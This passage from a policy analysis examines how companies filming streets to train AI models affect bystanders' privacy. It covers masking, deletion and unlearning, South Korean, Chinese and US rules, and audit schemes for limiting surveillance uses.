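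Errors also cluster in the barn footage. In a pilot, detections of the same visible person were up to 3.4 seconds apart, or about 85 frames at 25 frames a second. The software therefore keeps each box in place for two seconds before and after a detection. This works well in a barn, where people appeared rarely and the boxes affected only 6.8 per cent of frames, but on a busy pavement, boxes held that long would cover much of the picture.

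Selecting clips before masking them saves money as well as reducing exposure. If someone is always in view, the software checks about five frames a second. At the speeds Yang and Hostens report, a city with 100 cameras would then need roughly 120 graphics processors running all day. If it first picked 1 per cent of its clips at random, it would need only one or two.

Removing people from footage works for training a model that counts lorries, but not for training one that has to detect pedestrians, because the footage no longer contains any.

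### Deleting the footage

Deleting footage after a set period avoids all these detection errors, provided that the company also deletes everything made from the footage. Embeddings, captions and records of who moved where take up far less space than video, so the company has little practical reason to delete them too. If it keeps them, it may no longer be able to show what the woman looked like, but it could still look up when she passed.

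The CommonPool collection consists of links to images, which each user downloads from the original websites. When Hong and colleagues tried this in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links in their sample failed, many because the image was gone or the site refused access. But the collection still included the captions and other details, and anyone who had downloaded the images earlier could still have them.

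Lu's immersive video dataset doesn't blur bystanders and relies on removal requests instead. Lu argues that the camera's original files can't be anonymised without re-encoding them. That is true of those files, but the dataset also includes ordinary compressed copies, in which Lu could have masked people. The dataset's terms describe identifying or tracking people as an unintended use. Users have to request access, but the system grants it automatically.

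Requests could work better here than in most collections, because the dataset contains only 37 minutes of video and 575 stills. A visitor to one of the exhibitions could look through all of it in an evening, whereas nobody could check Milestone's 750,000 hours. But the visitor would first have to learn that the dataset exists.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. The reliable method is to retrain it from scratch without them, which can take as much computation as the original training.

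In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines their answers. To remove a clip, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 20 parts, this takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. But if a woman appears in nine clips and the developer assigned them to parts at random, removing them all means retraining about seven of the 20 models on average. Grouping clips by camera would keep the clips of her at one junction together. In either case, someone has to find her in the footage first.

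Other methods adjust the finished model. A simple one reverses the usual training step for the unwanted clips, changing the parameters θ to θ + η∇L instead of θ − η∇L, so that the error on those clips grows. Ordinary training continues on the other clips. This takes much less computing, but it is hard to tell whether the information has been removed or just no longer appears in the model's output.

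Tests give reason to doubt how well unlearning works. A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 asked teams to make a model that estimates age from faces forget some of its training pictures. Nearly 1,200 teams took part, and the organisers also had to work out how to measure forgetting. In 2025 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning methods designed to preserve a language model's general abilities left 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge in place on average. When the researchers stored the parameters at lower precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding largely undid it.

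A vision model might behave differently, and no published test appears to measure how well unlearning removes a bystander from a model trained on street video. The harm to most bystanders is probably small, because a model is unlikely to memorise a clip that appears only once in its training data. If a model reproduces someone, applying current unlearning methods is weak evidence that it has become anonymous in the EDPB's sense. Retraining the model or destroying it, as the FTC required of Everalbum, is more dependable. Removing data before training can also have side effects. Hong and colleagues cite research in which removing some people's personal information led a model to memorise more of what remained.

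### People who were never in the footage

All these safeguards protect the people in the footage, but they do much less for people who are later tracked on other cameras with the finished model. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model could learn to match pictures of people almost as well from footage with every person removed. Blurring or replacing people leaves a model more to learn from than removing them does.

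Blurring faces in training data lowers a model's accuracy only slightly, which makes it attractive to developers. But the small loss is also a sign that the model has learned almost the same things as it would have without blurring, including some that could help with surveillance. CommonPool's creators found that models trained on its blurred version could still classify people by race and gender much better than chance.

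Whole-body replacement could even preserve the data needed to train a tracking model. Good software keeps each synthetic person's appearance consistent throughout a clip so that the figures don't flicker. A developer can therefore track each figure from frame to frame and collect many pictures labelled as the same person, as researchers did with YouTube videos of real people. The woman at the junction would no longer be in the training data, but the model could still learn from her replacement how to follow someone down a street.

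## Whether video collection for training needs its own rules

Outside Europe, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to blur, mask or delete street footage. A legislature could require these steps or rely on existing laws about cameras, face measurements and police searches. The better choice depends on whether filming people for training harms them in ways those laws don't cover.

### The case for separate rules

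Since the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has argued that people do not give up their privacy by going outdoors. According to her theory of contextual integrity, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a practice threatens privacy when it moves information in ways that break those norms. To judge a practice, Nissenbaum asks who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

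When a woman crosses a junction, other pedestrians see her coat and which way she is going, and soon forget both. A delivery robot may record the same things, but it sends them to a company that keeps the pictures and uses them to build a product. Because the recipient and the terms have changed, the theory can explain how the woman loses some privacy even though the robot recorded nothing that a passer-by couldn't see. Nissenbaum also argued in 1998 that scattered facts become more revealing when someone compiles them, and the D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about Jones's car 12 years later.

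Nissenbaum favours existing norms by default, but accepts a new use of information if it better serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting. Filming pedestrians so that a robot can avoid them would probably pass this test, but selling the same footage to insurers probably wouldn't. Training is harder to judge because it may make future robots safer without benefiting the people filmed. The theory also gives less guidance where norms are still forming, since filming may become the norm if companies film pavements for ten years before anyone objects.

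*The Third-Party Privacy Problem* (Sella-Villa, 2026) explains why privacy law protects bystanders poorly. Most of it assumes a relationship between a company and a customer, but a robotaxi also records many people who have no relationship with the company. In Sella-Villa's account, the problem arises when a company can collect and keep data about outsiders and the law encourages or requires it to process the data further. Cars in Europe meet both conditions, because the rules on vehicle approval and product liability push manufacturers to keep analysing what their sensors record. A manufacturer that wanted to protect pedestrians' privacy would have to avoid collecting the data, and might then build a less safe car.

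If a legal duty justifies the processing, a pedestrian cannot use the GDPR to object to it or to have the data erased. She can still learn about the processing and get a copy of the data, but Sella-Villa calls the loss of the other rights a "privacy rights cliff". Pedestrians may lose fewer rights when video is used for training, since they can object if a company relies on legitimate interests, as Waymo does. But few could find themselves in the footage, so Sella-Villa's conclusion mostly holds for training too.

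Police can also obtain video that companies collect, without installing a camera or choosing a street to watch. Sella-Villa cites a 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Los Angeles police had published crime footage from a Waymo car.

Together these points suggest that individual rights are the wrong tool. The danger comes from an archive of nearly everyone's movements, and from models that remain in use after the developer has deleted the archive. If one pedestrian in a thousand objects and the company removes everyone who does, the archive still covers 99.9 per cent of people, and anyone with the finished model can still use it on those who objected. Governments control air pollution by limiting what a factory emits, not by asking each resident to consent to its smoke. Supporters of separate rules want a similar limit on companies that film streets.

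Sella-Villa hopes that the EU will write such limits into the checks that vehicles must pass before they go on sale. The AI Act directs the European Commission to consider the Act's requirements when it adopts delegated acts, which are detailed rules under existing laws. For cars, these could restrict what the sensors store and who receives it. These limits would bind the manufacturer before it filmed anyone and would not depend on bystanders knowing their rights. The proposal mainly identifies where rules could go, as Sella-Villa leaves the comparison of detailed remedies to later work.

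### The case against them

A law that covers only training video could miss most of the danger. A shopping centre that keeps a year of security video creates much the same kind of archive as a robot company that keeps a year of training video. If the law is stricter about training, the robot company has a reason to say its footage is for security. Opponents of separate rules prefer laws that cover all footage and focus on harmful uses, such as tracking someone without a warrant. Nguyen and colleagues' tests support their position, because removing people from the training footage barely reduced the models' ability to match people.

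This argument is much stronger in Europe than in the United States, where Congress has not passed a general privacy law.

Developers also need realistic footage. ZDNet Korea (2026) explains in *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"* that a driving model has to learn people's posture, small movements and position relative to vehicles. If masking hid these cues, protecting the people in the training data could lead to someone else's death, though the published tests of blurring have not measured that risk.

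Masking also takes time and money. The Asia Business Daily's *The Future of Transportation in Seoul* reports experts' complaints that privacy rules hold back self-driving cars in South Korea. It puts the country three to four years behind the United States and China, but it also attributes the delay to unresolved questions about liability and insurance, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from privacy rules.

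In the US, a law aimed only at training would be easier to challenge under the First Amendment than a general limit on keeping footage. It could also protect the companies that have already filmed the most. Tesla trains on footage from the cars it has sold, and in November 2025 the South Korean government promised to let domestic manufacturers do the same, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces Measures to Enhance Competitiveness of Autonomous Vehicle Industry*. If a country banned new collection, Tesla would keep its existing footage, while a start-up could not gather any. Legislators could reduce this advantage with a deletion deadline that also covers old footage, but companies would still have the models they had trained on it.

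### South Korea's bargain over unblurred footage

South Korea has rules specifically for cameras that move. In September 2023 it added Article 25-2 to its privacy act to cover filming for business with devices such as self-driving vehicles, robots, drones and body cameras, according to the law firm Yulchon's *PIPC Publishes New Guideline* (2024). In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation of the act, *Personal Information Protection Act*, the definition of these devices includes ones that people wear, so it could cover smart glasses used for work.

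The act, as quoted in Prighter's *Restriction on Operation of Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*, bars businesses from using these devices to film identifiable people in public unless an exception applies. A business can film if it has one of the act's general grounds for collecting personal data, such as consent. It can also film people if it clearly announces the filming and they do not refuse, as long as it stays within reasonable limits and is unlikely to infringe their rights unduly. It must announce the filming with a light, a sound, a sign or something similar. In its 2024 guide, the privacy commission asks operators of self-driving cars to display signs on the front and both sides, according to The Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI*.

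The second exception in Article 25-2 treats a person's failure to object as permission to record them. This still gives pedestrians in Seoul more protection than those in most American cities, where nobody has to tell them about the camera. But the article does not explain how a pedestrian could refuse when no one is in the vehicle.

The 2024 guide also said that developers should normally blur faces, or otherwise hide people's identities, before training on such footage. Companies that needed the original video could apply to the regulatory sandbox, which grants temporary exemptions with extra safety conditions. The Asia Business Daily reports that four companies got exemptions in 2024, including the delivery-robot developers Neubility and Woowa Brothers. Exemptions last two years, or four at most. In January 2026 the commission said it would also let companies choose the places where they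 needed unblurred video (The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Commission Holds Regulatory Rationalization Meeting with Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (2026)).

A permanent exception for self-driving vehicles has been in force since 18 June 2026. It allows anyone with a temporary permit to test such a vehicle to film people and use the unblurred footage for research and development. The permit holder may not use the video for anything else, must protect it from leaks, and must destroy it after five years, according to Seoul Shinmun's *New Laws will Take Effect to Protect Citizens and Promote Industries*. Failing to secure or destroy the video as required can bring criminal penalties or fines, according to GCA Korea's *Korea Updates Video Information Management Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

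Instead of requiring blurring, the law bans other uses of the footage and sets a five-year limit on keeping it. That is reasonable if driving models need footage with visible faces, but five years is a long time to keep a record of people's movements. For footage recorded before the law took effect, the five years start on the day it took effect, so a company that filmed a street in 2020 can keep the recording until June 2031. Critics of such laws predict this kind of advantage for established companies.

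In August 2026, South Korea's parliament extended the idea beyond vehicles. ZDNet Korea reports that companies will be able to ask the privacy commission for permission to develop AI with personal data they lawfully collected for another purpose. They will have to show that data without identifying details would not be good enough and that the project serves a public or social need. The commission will decide new kinds of cases within 30 days and familiar ones within 15, and will publish information about how it runs the scheme. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so no company can use it before February 2027. Having a regulator decide in advance is a real safeguard, though 30 days is a short time to test a developer's claim that only the original footage is adequate.

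The penalties have grown at the same time. A company can now be fined up to 10 per cent of its revenue for a grave or repeated violation of the privacy act (안, 2026, in *개보위, 개인정보 보호체계 '예방 중심' 전환*). The heavier fines took effect on 11 September 2026 (박, 2026, in *과징금 세지고 CEO 책임 커진다…11일 개인정보보호법 새 체계 가동*). The commission took action against 23 businesses in 2021 under the older rules on fixed cameras (Koo, in *CCTV Recording Notice Board Must Be Installed or Fines May Be Imposed*), but it does not appear to have penalised anyone under Article 25-2.

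### China's rules for cars

China's rules on vehicle data, which took effect in October 2021, allow a car's cameras to film people outside it for safe driving, even though the manufacturer cannot ask for their consent. If the data then leave the car, the manufacturer must first make them anonymous, for example by deleting the frames that show identifiable people or masking their faces. The car can therefore use clear footage of pedestrians to avoid them, while the company receives footage without their faces. As the tests of face replacement showed, a pedestrian's coat and walk may still identify her.

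The rules also classify outside video that contains faces or licence plates as "important data", which companies must store in China and may not send abroad without a security assessment. These requirements protect people from companies and foreign governments, but they do not keep the footage from the Chinese police.

In April 2024 an industry association and China's computer emergency centre announced that 76 car models from six manufacturers, including BYD and Tesla, had met requirements that included anonymising faces outside the car. The announcement is good evidence that testers can check such a rule on a finished vehicle, but much weaker evidence of how manufacturers treat the data later.

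### Plate-reader laws and city ordinances in the US

About half of American states have no law specific to licence plate readers. The others mostly limit how long police may keep the records and who may see them. New Hampshire requires police to delete a record within three minutes unless it leads to an alert. Since July 2025, Virginia has let police keep records for 21 days. Of the two residents' cars, the one Norfolk's cameras photographed more often would appear about 74 times in 21 days of records. Under New Hampshire's limit, police could almost never look up where a driver had been.

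States have enforced some of these laws. California bars its police from sharing plate data with agencies in other states, and in October 2025 the state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for doing so. Illinois officials audited Flock after the Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion and said in August 2025 that the company had unlawfully given federal border officers access to Illinois data. Limits on sharing are relatively easy to enforce because the systems record who searched them.

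More than 20 cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances, which typically require elected officials to approve a surveillance technology before a department buys or uses it. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance banned city departments from using facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had got around the ban by asking other agencies to run searches for them. That same year, voters let police try some new technologies for up to a year without prior approval.

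Almost none of these rules would affect a private company that films people to train a model, because most of the state laws cover license plates and most of the ordinances cover city departments. A city might still be able to use an ordinance to stop its police from signing up for access to the company's archive.

### Ten cities of pavement

In the Magok district of Seoul, a delivery robot called Gaemi, Korean for "ant", drives among pedestrians and cars. Its maker, Robotis, is gathering driving data during deliveries, according to ETNews's photo report *도심 속, AI 배달로봇* (2026). If a larger company ran 50 such robots in each of ten cities for eight hours a day, with one camera per robot, it would record about 1.5 million hours of video a year.

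Suppose also that each city's robots share 400 kilometres of pavement, or one robot for every eight kilometres, and travel at walking speed, five kilometres an hour. A woman walks through the area for 40 minutes each working day. Half the robots on her route come towards her at a combined ten kilometres an hour, and the rest move along with her and never catch up, so the average closing speed is five. The number of robots she meets per hour is:

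5 km/h ÷ 8 km = 0.625

That is about 0.4 a day, or 104 in a year of 250 working days.

A government could limit the company at five points:

| Point and example of a limit | Harm it mainly prevents | Main cost | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection: store video only around near misses and other difficult moments | The company keeping a record of most passers-by | Developers lose events they did not think to look for | Walk past robots and see what the company stored |
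| Retention and linking: delete after 30 days, and never match people between clips | A trail of one person's movements | Less material for later models | Search storage for old files and embeddings of people |
| Training: no training to recognise a person on different days | New tracking abilities | Extra records, and disputes about ordinary pedestrian tracking | Inspect training records and code |
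| Release: test the model first, and never publish raw footage | The spread of those abilities, and of people's pictures | Less open research | Repeat the tests on the released model |
| Use and police access: a warrant to search for a person, and a log of every search | Tracking of individuals | Slower investigations | Compare the log with what left the archive |

A limit on collection can't stop a robot from seeing people, because it needs to see them to avoid hitting them. Sella-Villa separates data that a vehicle needs for immediate safety from data that manufacturers use to improve later versions, and the law could allow the first while restricting the second. If the company stored 1 per cent of its video, chosen without regard to who was in it, it would keep about one of the woman's 104 encounters. Inspectors could check compliance by walking past robots, noting the times, and then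 demanding whatever the company held from those minutes.

The company could also limit how often it stores video of the same street. The scaling studies that Amirian and colleagues reviewed found that robots learn more from new places than from repeats of familiar ones. Repeated footage builds a trail of the woman's movements, so limiting it might protect her a great deal without making the model much worse. But those studies mostly concern robots that handle objects. To train a robot to react to a child running after a ball, the company may need thousands of hours of video of the same pavements to capture it happening once.

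The retention period greatly affects how much the archive reveals about the woman. At any moment it would contain about one sighting of her under a three-day limit, nine under a 30-day limit and 520 under the five years that South Korea allows for cars. Nine may be enough to suggest where she works, so the ban on matching people between clips matters too. Engineers can still search for icy pavements if their software masks people before it makes the embeddings. An auditor can look for forbidden files on the company's own servers but may miss a copy at a contractor. This limit is not specific to training, and a law could apply it equally to a shopping centre's security archive.

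Limiting what software is trained to do requires a rule specifically about training. Compulsory blurring would do little to protect strangers whom someone later tracks with the model. A more direct rule would forbid the company to train software to match the same person across different robots or days. It would have to allow matching within a single clip, because a robot must be able to match a pedestrian stepping in front of it to the one it detected a second earlier. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need a record of each training run, including the clips used and the error the software was trained to reduce. Keeping these records would cost a company little, but a dishonest company could omit a run, and inspecting the finished model might not reveal the omission.

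Before a company releases a model, testers could measure how well it matches people in footage from cameras that weren't used in its training, and compare it with a freely available model such as CLIP. If the company's model does no better, blocking its release would protect hardly anyone. If it does much better, the company could keep the model and supply only the outputs customers need, such as the positions of pedestrians. A buyer with the full model can train it further, which may bring out abilities the testers didn't find. Raw footage deserves a stricter rule than models because copies can stay in use for years, as copies of the Duke dataset have.

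Limits on how video is used protect people no matter who filmed them or why. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, for checking compliance with such limits on streets that cameras film continuously. Before any output from the AI leaves the system, the operator must declare which cameras and times the output covers and what it is for. An independent body called the Recorder, which never sees the footage, compares the declaration with the legal rules and enters its decision in a ledger that is hard to alter.

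An operator could still lie, for example by claiming to look for a missing child. Unannounced audits are meant to catch this by comparing the declaration with what the operator actually released. Fujii says that the expected cost of misuse should exceed the expected benefit, which gives a simple condition:

p × d × S > B

Here p is the chance that auditors examine a given release, d is the chance that they recognise the misuse, S is the penalty and B is what the operator gains. If auditors examine 2 per cent of the robot company's releases and recognise 80 per cent of the misuse in them, deterring a lie worth $10,000 requires a penalty above $625,000. A company that lied 100 times would have about a 20 per cent chance of never being caught. Modest audits can therefore deter habitual misuse, but a single very valuable search might still be worth the risk.

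Fujii accepts that the design has gaps. Someone who bypasses the system's firewall leaves no entry in the ledger, the operators might gain influence over the Recorder, and the audits would enforce the rules even if they were unfair. The method also suits searches better than training. Auditors can see whether a released clip shows a missing child, but they can't tell from a model's parameters whose footage it was trained on, so they would also need the training records.

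Fujii's standard for public acceptance is stricter than South Korea's law. Zorz reports that an earlier experiment put 11 cameras on streetlight poles, with notice to all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave positive opinions, but Fujii considers these insufficient without evidence that people had not changed their routes or stayed away from gatherings. He considers someone resigned if she agrees only because she can't avoid the cameras. Under Article 25-2, the robot company could take the woman's silence as permission, but Fujii's test would also require it to find out whether she had started walking to work another way.
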